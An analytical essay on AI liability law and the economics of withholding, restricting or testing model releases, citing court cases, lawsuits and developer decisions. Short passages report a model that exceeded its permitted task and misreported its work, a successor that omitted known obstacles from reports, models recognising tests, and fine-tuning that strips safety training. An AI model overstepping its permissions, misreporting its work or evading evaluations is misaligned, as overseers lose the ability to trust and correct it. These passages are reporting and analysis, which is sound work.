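*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* cites the Ford Pinto, a car whose design made deadly explosions more likely, in support of its argument. Ford argued that a safety feature costing $11 a car would have cost $137m in total and prevented only $49.5m of harm. The jury found Ford negligent anyway. According to the article, comparing individuals would have favoured fitting the feature. But Ford's figures imply about 12.5 million vehicles, so the expected harm averaged about $4 a vehicle, which is also less than $11. Comparing individuals therefore favours the feature only if some people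 faced much more than the average risk, or if Ford undervalued the harm, as the jurors may have thought.

The article's other main example is Maria Calles's suit against Scripto, a maker of cigarette lighters, for failing to make them childproof. Childproofing would have cost $50m, or a matter of cents per lighter, and would have prevented at least $200m in damage. The Illinois Supreme Court allowed the claim to go forward, and the parties settled. Childproofing is justified whether one compares totals or individuals, so this case doesn't show which comparison courts prefer either.

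### Negligence or strict liability?

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it took reasonable care, so the court doesn't have to weigh the precaution and the developer does so itself. In the safeguard example, the developer compares its own cost of $30m with $100m in damages and installs the safeguard, although this leaves society $20m worse off. A court applying negligence could prevent this by counting the safeguard's full cost of $120m. Perry therefore thinks that harmful precautions are a bigger problem under strict liability and need more radical solutions there.

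Ramakrishnan bases much of his case for negligence on the same point. A foundation model, the kind on which frontier AI systems are built, has so many uses that much of its benefit is likely to go to people who never pay for it. Strict liability would make the developer bear all the harm without crediting it with all the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a student learns to break into computers and steals from someone. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, and he doubts any court would accept that.

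He adds that strict liability would give a developer more reason to refuse medical questions. The developer would have to pay, for instance, whenever a user used an answer about the safe dose of a common medicine to harm himself. Under negligence, the developer pays only if providing the information was unreasonable.

But Perry's survey of the case law weakens this argument. If courts leave other people's costs out of the burden, negligence law doesn't automatically count benefits to outsiders either. Its wording does allow courts to count them, since the restatement that Cooter and Porat quote weighs a risk against the "utility of the act" without specifying whose. Ramakrishnan relies partly on another step, in which a judge decides whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. Judges sometimes find no duty because liability would harm the community. Such rulings can protect valuable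 activities, but a judge who rules out a duty for a whole class of cases excuses developers that omitted a harmless $30m safeguard along with those that omitted one with $90m of side effects.

The strongest economic argument for strict liability concerns how much people do an activity, rather than how carefully they do it. In an example from the economist Steven Shavell, a court can ask whether a driver went too fast, but it won't ask whether his trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. If he had to pay for every accident, he would consider that risk himself when deciding whether to drive.

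The same applies to selling AI agents. Suppose that a developer takes all reasonable care and earns $5,000 from each sale, and that each sale still causes $8,000 of expected harm to outsiders. Whether the sale is good for society depends on what users and others gain from it:

| Gain to users and others | Net gain to society | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | −$2,000 | Sells | Doesn't sell |
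| $6,000 | +$3,000 | Sells | Doesn't sell |

Negligence gives the wrong result in the first row and strict liability in the second. Shavell proposes combining strict liability with a subsidy for benefits to others. With a subsidy of $6,000 in the second row, the developer would make $3,000 on each sale, so it would go ahead. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favours strict liability for advanced AI, also recommends subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't stop a developer from blocking useful but risky answers, because the developer would get the subsidy either way. A subsidy would have to reward particular capabilities in particular circumstances, and he thinks no government is likely to manage this soon.

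Weil's main argument, as Ramakrishnan reports it, is that some harm will come from behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent. The developer may then have taken every reasonable precaution, in which case a negligence claim would fail. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be careless, and courts have sometimes held that a company should not have sold a product at all. That seems right about the decision to release, but it doesn't address how widely the developer then sells the model, and a court seems very unlikely to rule that a developer should have sold a fifth fewer subscriptions.

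Weil also points to a problem of proof, because someone injured by a model that the developer failed to test must show that the test would have prevented the injury. The test in the earlier example catches 80% of dangerous models, so if the developer would have withheld any model it flagged, the victim can show that testing would probably have prevented the harm. But if models learn to recognise the test and the figure falls to 40%, the victim loses, even though skipping the test made the injury more likely.

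Ramakrishnan notes that courts have often relaxed this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. This rule would help many people injured by AI, but courts can choose whether to apply it.

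Some supporters of strict liability would limit it to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. Finding flaws in complicated software helps both defenders and attackers. It would be treated differently from sending emails because it carries more risk, but courts already consider risk when they judge negligence. Existing law is also an obstacle, because courts have generally refused to treat selling a dangerous thing, as opposed to using it, as abnormally dangerous.

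Weil combines strict liability with punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. A court could use punitive damages to charge a developer for disasters it risked but could never have paid for. If an accident revealed that the developer had run a 1-in-1,000 risk of a $1tn disaster, the expected harm would be $1bn, and the court could add that to the award. Under existing law, however, courts generally reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's rights, so a developer that took every known precaution would not normally have to pay them.

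### When it is safer not to know

Both kinds of liability can discourage a developer from looking for risks. A study that finds a danger may later help a victim prove what caused the injury. It may also show that the developer knew of the danger, which makes punitive damages more likely. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for AI, because society depends heavily on developers to discover what their own models can do.

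Suppose a $2m study of how a chatbot affects depressed users has a one-in-five chance of finding a serious problem. If it does, there is a one-in-ten chance that a jury will later see the report and award an extra $100m. The study's expected legal cost is therefore another $2m, which brings its total expected cost to the developer to $4m. A developer that cared only about money might decide not to run it.

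Careful testing can also help a defendant, because it is evidence of reasonable care. This is one reason Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would make the problem worse in some respects. He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let anyone download its model. If it does, there will be no central record of how people use the model, so the victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove that the attacker used it. Under negligence, the developer also has to consider that choosing the riskier form of release may look careless. It would not have that concern under strict liability, where carelessness is irrelevant, but it would still benefit from being hard to trace.

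Writing down a cost-benefit comparison can be risky too. Simons describes experiments by the economist Kip Viscusi in which mock jurors were more likely to impose punitive damages on companies that had compared the costs and benefits of a precaution, even when the comparison justified leaving it out. A developer that makes the comparison the Hand formula calls for may therefore end up worse off than one that never made it.

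Legislatures could reverse some of these incentives. Ramakrishnan suggests, for example, extra damages for developers that fail to investigate harm or to employ independent evaluators. But he doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and concludes that the law should require developers to look for risks and should give outsiders the power to check that they do.

### Treating a model as a product

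Someone injured by a product can often sue under product liability as well as negligence. A common test for defective design, the risk-utility test, compares a design's benefits with its risks. In California, the injured person must first show that the defendant made or sold the product and that its design was a substantial factor in causing harm. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what costs and disadvantages that design would have had.

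This resembles the Hand formula, with the safer design as the added precaution, but here the defendant has to prove its case. In the safeguard example, the safer design is the model with the safeguard. Its cost is the developer's $30m, and its disadvantages clearly include the users' $50m. It is less clear whether they include the outsiders' $40m. If a jury left out the $40m, it would compare $80m with $100m and find the design without the safeguard defective.

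Ramakrishnan fears that product liability will steer courts towards the interests of consumers, because courts developed it to protect them. Under product liability's other common test for a defective design, a product is defective if it was less safe than consumers expected, which can work against victims who aren't consumers. He cites a case in which someone had made fertiliser into a weapon. The court dismissed the victims' claim against the manufacturer because they couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. By the same reasoning, a model that does exactly what a criminal asks might not be defective.

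The word "design" also fits AI models badly. A developer chooses a model's instructions, but much of the model's behaviour emerges from training, and the complaint may be that the developer didn't test it enough to find out what it would do. Jurors who are asked about an alternative design can still consider testing, but only indirectly, while in a negligence claim they can be asked directly whether the developer tested enough.

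Product liability also covers only products that somebody sells or distributes commercially. It wouldn't apply if thieves stole a model from a careless developer, or if a model used only internally broke into another company's systems. Negligence could apply in both cases. Ramakrishnan is still open to adding product liability alongside negligence for obvious malfunctions, such as a chatbot that encourages a user's suicide. He would also let victims of such malfunctions take a negligence claim to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

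### The chatbot cases

American courts have begun to hear claims of this kind but have so far issued few rulings. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbots. In 2025 a federal court in Florida declined to dismiss the case and held that the chatbot was a product for product liability purposes. In January 2026 Bloomberg Law reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle this case and four related ones. The ruling therefore remains an early decision by one trial court, and no jury weighed the cost of a safer chatbot against the harm.

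Other courts need not follow that ruling. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled whether software in general is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. In 2023, a California state court held that social media platforms were not products, but allowed negligence claims against them to continue.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, which Adam Raine's family filed in California in August 2025, bears more directly on what a precaution costs. Raine was a teenager who died by suicide, allegedly after ChatGPT encouraged him. The complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by one day, squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and overruled staff who wanted more time. If so, the omitted precaution was longer testing, and much of its burden would have been the cost of delay. Several later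 lawsuits make similar allegations about the same launch, including one over a man who killed his mother after the chatbot allegedly confirmed his delusions about her.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It also alleged that Raine already had a mental illness, which bears on whether the chatbot caused his death. At that stage no court had decided whether the testing was adequate or whether more testing would have made a difference.

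In the parts of the answer that Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI defends the testing it did and doesn't argue that more would have cost too much. That may simply be its view of the facts, but it would also be prudent. Simons reports that defence lawyers tend to avoid telling jurors that a precaution wasn't worth its cost, for fear of provoking punitive damages. If AI companies are equally cautious, juries may rarely hear about the losses that delay causes users and outsiders, even where the law would allow juries to count them.

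## When should an AI product be withheld?

The lawsuits over GPT-4o ask whether OpenAI should have tested it for longer. Sometimes the question is whether a company should sell a product at all. In economic terms, it should withhold the product if no feasible mix of safeguards, access limits and price leaves the total benefits above the total harms and costs. If W is benefits minus harms and costs, counted for everyone, that means withholding when

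- max W(s, a, p) < 0

where s stands for the safeguards, a for who gets access and p for the price. The zero on the right is what society gets if nobody sells the product. A company that shows only that a full release would do harm hasn't met this test, because a narrower release might still do good. Price matters because a high one can discourage uses that are risky and worth little, though it won't stop a criminal who expects to steal much more than he pays.

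When companies have withheld AI products, they have usually done so only temporarily. A delay is right when the later release would improve on an immediate one by enough to outweigh the benefits people lose while they wait.

### Careful but still not worth selling

Suppose a product is worth $50m more to its users than it costs to make, and the developer can choose among three levels of precaution:

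| Precautions | Cost | Remaining harm | Cost plus harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $100m | $100m |
| Moderate | $20m | $45m | $65m |
| Extensive | $60m | $30m | $90m |

Moderate precautions are best, because extensive ones cost another $40m and prevent only another $15m of harm. A court using the Hand formula would therefore require no more than moderate precautions from the developer. But even with those precautions, the product leaves society $15m worse off, because costs and harm total $65m and the benefit is $50m. The formula doesn't assess whether people would be better off without the product.

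### When a restricted release is best

Now suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in software. The people who gain most are those who maintain important software, and the developer can find out who they are. It could release the model to everyone, add a filter that blocks most security work, or give the full model only to defenders it has vetted. In millions of dollars:

| Option | Gain to defenders | Gain to other users | Harm | Filter and vetting | Net |
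| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full release | 300 | 200 | 700 | 0 | −200 |
| Filtered release | 60 | 180 | 220 | 30 | −10 |
| Vetted defenders only | 270 | 0 | 40 | 30 | +200 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Restricted release keeps more than half of the benefit and only about 6% of the harm. It would do much worse if the defenders were a million small businesses that the developer couldn't vet. It also depends on the vetted users keeping their access to themselves. If stolen passwords raised the harm from $40m to more than $240m, it would be better not to release the product at all.

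The developer could also give defenders the full model and everyone else the filtered one. With this filter, the public version would add $180m of benefit, $220m of harm and another $30m of cost, so society would be better off without it. If a better filter cut the harm to $100m, the public version would be worth adding. A developer may therefore be right to serve only defenders at first and everyone else a few months later.

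### Why courts seldom ban a category

Someone suing over an injury caused by a product's design usually has to point to a feasible safer design. They can't do that if their complaint is that no version of the product should be on sale. The New Jersey Supreme Court allowed such a claim in *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp.* (1983). Gary O'Brien had dived into an above-ground pool with about three and a half feet of water. His hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom and he hit his head. The court held that a jury could find the pool's risks greater than its usefulness even if there was no better way to make the bottom.

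The state legislature largely reversed this rule in 1987. Under its statute, a manufacturer is generally not liable for a design if no practical alternative existed. The statute makes an exception for an egregiously unsafe product with little or no usefulness, if it endangers people other than its users or carries risks that users can't be expected to know about. Similarly, Maryland's highest court let victims of cheap handguns sue the makers in 1985, but three years later the legislature overturned that ruling and set up a board to decide which handguns dealers could sell.

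The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, noted in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on products liability (1998) that several courts had suggested imposing liability without proof of a safer alternative when a design is "manifestly unreasonable", meaning very dangerous and of little social value. One of its examples is a novelty cigar that explodes. It did not extend this narrow exception to alcohol, firearms or above-ground pools. In 2006 the Iowa Supreme Court refused to apply it to a backyard trampoline.

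James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, who drafted the *Restatement*, had argued against category liability in *Closing the American Products Liability Frontier* (1991). A jury sees one injured person, but it would have to judge the product for millions of users who aren't in court. It would also have to decide where the category ends and predict what people would do without the product, since some people who couldn't buy a pool would swim in a river. A legislature can hold hearings, license some sellers and change its mind, whereas two juries may reach opposite verdicts on the same product. These are good reasons for caution, but a legislature may do nothing for years, and in the meantime a lawsuit may be the only way for outsiders to be heard.

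A frontier model would meet New Jersey's condition about danger to other people, but clearly not the condition that the product have little use. Its victims would also rarely need a category claim, because the same model with a better filter is an alternative design. An app whose only real use is making sexual images of people without their consent would be a more plausible candidate for such a claim.

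According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, Florida's attorney general sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks. Such an order would put a condition on selling the product rather than ban its sale.

### What companies have held back

With courts and legislatures mostly standing aside, developers have made these decisions themselves. Access limits help most when the danger comes from particular users, so it matters what each company was worried about:

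| Product | Held back from | When | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Everyone except selected defenders | From April 2026 | Misuse by attackers |
| Advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra | Everyone except approved users | From September 2026 | Misuse by attackers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The public | Planned for October 2026 | The model's own behaviour |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat | Users under 18 | From November 2025 | Effects on the users themselves |

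Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* also promises up to $100m in free use. That figure overstates the cost to Anthropic, which pays for computing power rather than the list price of $125 per million output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces). The list price was about three times what Anthropic later charged for Mythos 5.2.

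Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, so users without access lost more than a hacking tool. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that it broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

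If the model would have added 5% to the value American Claude users got, as the earlier estimate for Fable 5 assumed, four months without it cost them about $540m. But Anthropic would have needed some of that time to finish the model anyway, and it may also have lacked the computing power for a general release. iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, which summarises a Bloomberg article, describes Mythos as expensive to run at a time when Anthropic was struggling to meet demand for its existing products. It adds that a limited release makes it harder for Chinese companies to copy the model. To the extent that Anthropic would have held the model back for these reasons anyway, the loss from the delay wasn't a cost of safety.

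Anthropic published a 244-page model card describing its tests, but outsiders couldn't repeat them, and the early accounts came mostly from the company and its partners. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. The benchmark results are a fair reason to doubt that Mythos was unique. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, because a disaster could have been likely enough to justify the restriction and still not have happened. OpenAI also had a vetting programme, through which it planned to distribute a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to more organisations than Anthropic's 50 or so (Dataconomy, 2026).

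Anthropic now sells one underlying model in two forms, as in the example. Fable 5.2 has safeguards and is on general sale, while Mythos 5.2 goes only to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the safeguards lowered Fable's score on scientific research tasks by less than one percentage point (74.6% against 75.3%). If that is typical, most users lose little from the split, though biologists and security researchers who fail the vetting lose much more.

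OpenAI took this approach from the start with GPT-6 Astra. In September it put the model on general sale but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, planning to give more defenders access later. Ordinary users got the new model almost at once. The precautions mainly burdened defenders outside the programme, although OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also warns that safety checks may interrupt long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company accepted "significant compute cost" to monitor every use of the model with software tools.

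Withholding a function is only as effective as the safeguards that enforce it. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to bypass them, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past the model itself, though other filters might have stopped it.

The independent evidence for Astra was better than the evidence for Mythos Preview at its launch. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Astra took over the network in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. But Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error had started Astra further inside the network than the testers intended. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded at a median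 cost of $168 a run, so a high price would hardly deter serious attackers.

OpenAI tightened its limits on cybersecurity help when it released GPT-6.2. The company conceded that the limits restrict some legitimate research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Defenders without special access therefore got less help, even though the underlying model was better at finding flaws.

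The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved on 28 September, was that the model sometimes went beyond the task it had permission to do and misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Vetting customers would have helped much less here, because an honest customer can't prevent a model from exceeding its instructions.

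The same persistence made the model less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task got hard, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Customers lost that benefit for a while, and OpenAI lost sales just as Anthropic launched a competing model. But Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that OpenAI released a successor on 17 November, so the public waited roughly two to seven weeks longer than planned.

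The public had little evidence for judging this decision. Jain described the failures to the Wall Street Journal, but the press reports give no failure rates. The wait also did not solve every problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the GPT-6.2 safety report, which found the new models similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

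Google also limited access at first when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). A limited launch doesn't by itself show that a model is dangerous, since a company may want to test it with a few customers to find faults, or may lack the machines to serve everyone. Users who have to wait lose the same amount whatever the reason, but a delay that isn't for safety may not prevent any harm to offset that loss.

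Character.AI did the reverse of Anthropic, shutting out one identifiable group and still serving everyone else. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November, with a daily time limit until then. The company had about 20 million monthly users, and fewer than a tenth gave their age as under 18, so fewer than two million declared minors lost open-ended chat. The true number of minors affected may be higher, since some children lie about their age. The age checks also inconvenienced adults.

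The company cited news reports and regulators' questions about how such chat might affect teenagers even if content filters worked perfectly. If that worry is justified, better filters won't solve the problem. The lawsuits described terrible individual cases, but they couldn't show how often chat harmed teenagers or helped lonely ones. Some teenagers will have moved to other chatbots, perhaps with weaker protections, which reduces the harm prevented.

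### When a rival has already released one

Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 but held it back for fear of starting a race. Amodei later said the delay probably cost the company its lead in the consumer market, while "probably the world gained a few months", as NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT* reports. After ChatGPT came out, Anthropic no longer saw a reason to wait.

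A rival's release changes both the benefit and the harm that a second product adds. Suppose a model would bring $15m of benefit and $20m of harm a month if there were nothing like it on sale:

| Added each month by releasing | No similar product | Rival's is as easy to misuse | Rival's has good safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit | $15m | $3m | $3m |
| Harm | $20m | $1m | $20m |
| Net | −$5m | +$2m | −$17m |

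The benefit falls to $3m in both cases with a rival, because most users can already get what they need. Profit taken from the rival doesn't count, since it is a transfer. If criminals can already use the rival's product, a second one adds almost no harm and the developer may as well release it. But if the rival's safeguards work, releasing an unsafe model does even more net harm than it would with no rival, because criminals gain a tool they lacked and honest users gain little.

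A developer has a weaker excuse for releasing a dangerous model when a rival is expected to release one than when the rival already has. If a rival will sell an equally dangerous model in four months, waiting until then still avoids a net loss of $5m a month, or $20m in total. Going first may also prompt rivals to release sooner, in which case some of the harm from their products results from the developer's decision.

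Courts have long refused to accept common practice as a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost two barges. Few tugs had radios at the time, but Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

In October 2026, Anthropic said that China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so if Anthropic is right, there is now much less reason to keep Mythos Preview's skills from the public. The case for restricting newer models depends on how much more they can do than GLM-5.3. On one of Anthropic's cyber tests, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, so newer models may still be far enough ahead to be worth restricting. As freely available models improve, a developer should probably release the capabilities they already match and restrict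 only newer ones.

### Weights that can't be recalled

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off if it proves dangerous, but once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can withdraw every copy.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that criminals will find a way to do $200m of damage a month with a new model. If the developer hosts the model and can notice the problem and withdraw the model within a month, the expected harm is $10m. If it has published the weights and the damage continues for two years, until defences can stop it, the expected harm is $240m. To be justified, publication would have to bring at least $230m more benefit than hosting.

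Open weights bring extra benefits. Researchers can study the model, hospitals can run it without sending patients' records to another company, and competition pushes prices down. A developer can host the model first and publish the weights later, when it knows more about how people misuse it.

Safeguards offer weaker protection once a model's weights are published, because users can retrain it. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most of the safety training from Meta's models for less than $200 each. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is more durable. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues did this for biological threats and found that the missing knowledge was hard to restore with further training, even using 300 million tokens of relevant text. However,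 the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a request.

### Lives lost by waiting

Withholding a product can also lead to deaths, and automated cars are a clear example. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared policies for allowing these cars on American roads. One policy allowed them once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. The early policy saved more lives in nearly all scenarios in the short run and in all of them in the long run. In some scenarios, it saved over half a million more lives.

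Even a small improvement saves lives at once. The model also assumes that cars get safer as they gain experience on the road, so waiting for nearly perfect cars delays the experience that would help perfect them. The estimate is now of historical interest, because its scenarios had the cars on general sale around 2020.

In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of real driving by Waymo's driverless taxis in four American cities with human driving in the same areas. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes causing a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers worked for Waymo, and the 85% figure is based on very few crashes. The distance was too short to measure the effect on deaths, since at the national rate human drivers would be expected to have had fewer than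 one fatal crash over it.

About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If automated cars eventually took over all driving and prevented 85% of those deaths, they would save 34,000 lives a year. Delaying the whole changeover by one month would therefore lead to about 2,800 more deaths. This is true even if hardly any such cars are on the road today, because every later stage would also come a month late, and the extra deaths would add up to the number the cars would prevent in one month once they did all the driving. This estimate extrapolates from Waymo's record to roads, weather and types of crash that the record barely covers, but even a tenth as many deaths would be a lot to accept for a month of extra assurance.

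The same could be true of AI systems that diagnose disease or speed up the search for new drugs. A company that waits until its medical chatbot never makes a mistake may do great harm if many patients have no doctor to turn to instead. Requiring a product to be nearly perfect makes sense only if the alternatives people use in the meantime are also nearly perfect.

But self-driving cars have three features that make early release safer. People know how often human drivers crash, so they can tell whether self-driving cars do better. A single crash kills a few people at most, so a mistaken release does limited damage before people discover the mistake. And authorities can take the cars off the road. California suspended the permits of Waymo's competitor Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. An AI system that reads X-rays largely shares these features, but a model that can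 design a pathogen and whose weights anyone can download has none of them.

Waymo's record also came from a restricted release. The company first let its cars drive only in parts of a few cities, and it added more areas as the evidence accumulated.

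## What costs do frontier testing rules count, and who pays them?

California was able to take Cruise's driverless cars off the road because such cars need a permit there, but no American law requires a permit to release a frontier model. State laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to publish how they handle the most serious risks, which adds little to their costs. Several proposals from late 2026 would go further by requiring tests and waiting periods and creating a power to block dangerous models. These measures could cost developers and users a great deal.

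### The rules so far

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a summary of it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce those risks. They differ on whether outsiders must check the work.

| Rule | Outside checks | Who pays for the checks | Power to stop a release |
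| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions | Developer | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Optional | Developer | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Optional | Developer | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Developer | No |
| US and UK government institutes | Tests by agreement with the developer | Mostly taxpayers | No |
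| White House accord of September 2026 | Outside auditor, as a voluntary pledge | Developer | No |

Penalties also vary a lot. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Based on Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 3% would be about $2bn. California's maximum is $1m per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at that rate. New York's is $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

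In the six-week example, the developer could gain $280m by skipping the tests. If a law required them, a $2bn fine would deter the developer from skipping them if the chance of having to pay was above 14%. A $1m fine wouldn't be enough even if the developer were certain to pay it.

The 2025 versions of two California bills would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models (SB 813) and required AI auditors to enrol with the state (AB 1405). Auditors would probably pass the cost of enrolling on to the companies they audit.

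The American laws cover only very large harms. CSIS reports thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or $1bn in damage. A fraud that costs a million people $200 each does $200m of harm, well short of the $1bn threshold. The European rules also cover large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental damage, so a developer has to look for more kinds of danger.

According to CSIS, modest laws that match existing industry practice have passed, while stricter ones have failed. Legislators dropped compulsory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and none of the newer state bills includes an earlier California proposal to require that developers be able to shut a model down completely. Under EPA's baseline rule, a law that requires what developers already do costs almost nothing. It also prevents little harm at first, but it can stop a developer from abandoning a costly practice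 when a rival catches up.

### What official estimates count

Officials often estimate the cost of a rule by multiplying the hours of work it requires by a wage. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines two sets of American estimates. Neither concerns safety tests of frontier models, but both illustrate this method.

California wanted businesses to assess the risks of how they use personal data. After talking to people in the industry, the state's economists estimated that this would take each business 120 hours in the first year. They valued an hour at $56.40, the average of the hourly wages of a clerk, a compliance officer and a lawyer, so each business would pay $6,768. The total came to $89m if a quarter of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to comply, and $354m if all of them did.

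The US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the largest models report to it every quarter. It expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours each if all 15 were covered. The department didn't convert the hours into dollars, but at the lawyer's wage in the Californian estimate, they would cost each company about $33,500. Industry groups said the department's estimate was much too low, and the head of a payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

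Estimates of this kind are often unreliable. In a 2018 review that Rinehart cites, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, examined 200 of them. One was too low by as much as $270m, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Many rested on the personal judgment of analysts at the agency making the estimate.

Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours their companies would need to comply. For California's risk assessment, Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours in the first year and ChatGPT gave 90 to 250, compared with the official estimate of 120. For the federal reporting rule, Claude gave 1,140 hours, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280, compared with the official 333.

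Rinehart concluded that officials probably underestimate the costs, though he called all the estimates "heroic" and the models' answers a "gut check". The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Nobody compared the answers with the hours that companies actually spent, and the three models were trained on much the same text, so their answers are not independent. The answers may also assume different amounts of work. Rinehart took the idea from research that simulated 1,052 real people using long interviews with them, but he gave his models no interviews.

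For a frontier developer, the disagreement hardly matters. Even 580 hours at $56.40 comes to less than $33,000. The main problem with counting hours is what the method leaves out, as the six-week example shows:

| Type of estimate | What it counts | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paperwork | 333 hours of reporting | about $33,500 |
| Compliance | Running the tests | $20m |
| Developer's own | Tests and lost profit | $320m |
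| Social | Tests, lost profit and users' losses, less rivals' gains | $270m |

An official who used either of the first two figures would greatly understate the rule's cost, and a developer that quoted the third would overstate the cost to society by $50m. None of the four figures includes the $400m of harm that the tests prevent, which is needed to judge whether the rule is worthwhile.

Users can lose a lot even when the paperwork is cheap. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper on the cost of AI rules, cites research finding that the European Union's 2018 privacy law led about a third of the apps in Google's app store to leave it, and that consumer surplus from apps fell by about a third. Some official estimates cover only the government's own costs. One, for a vetoed California bill on children's chatbots, put the state's cost for a new standards board at $7.5m to $15m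 a year.

### Passing a federal review

A 1993 executive order requires federal agencies to compare a rule's costs and benefits with those of the alternatives if they expect the rule to affect the economy by $100m or more a year. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the analysis and can send the rule back. Laws passed by Congress don't go through this process, so Congress could impose a 60-day wait without any analysis. But an agency that used a general power to extend the wait would probably have to justify the extension.

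Suppose an agency required six weeks of tests before each of ten releases a year. With the figures in the example, the rule would cost society $2.7bn a year and prevent $4bn of harm, so it should pass.

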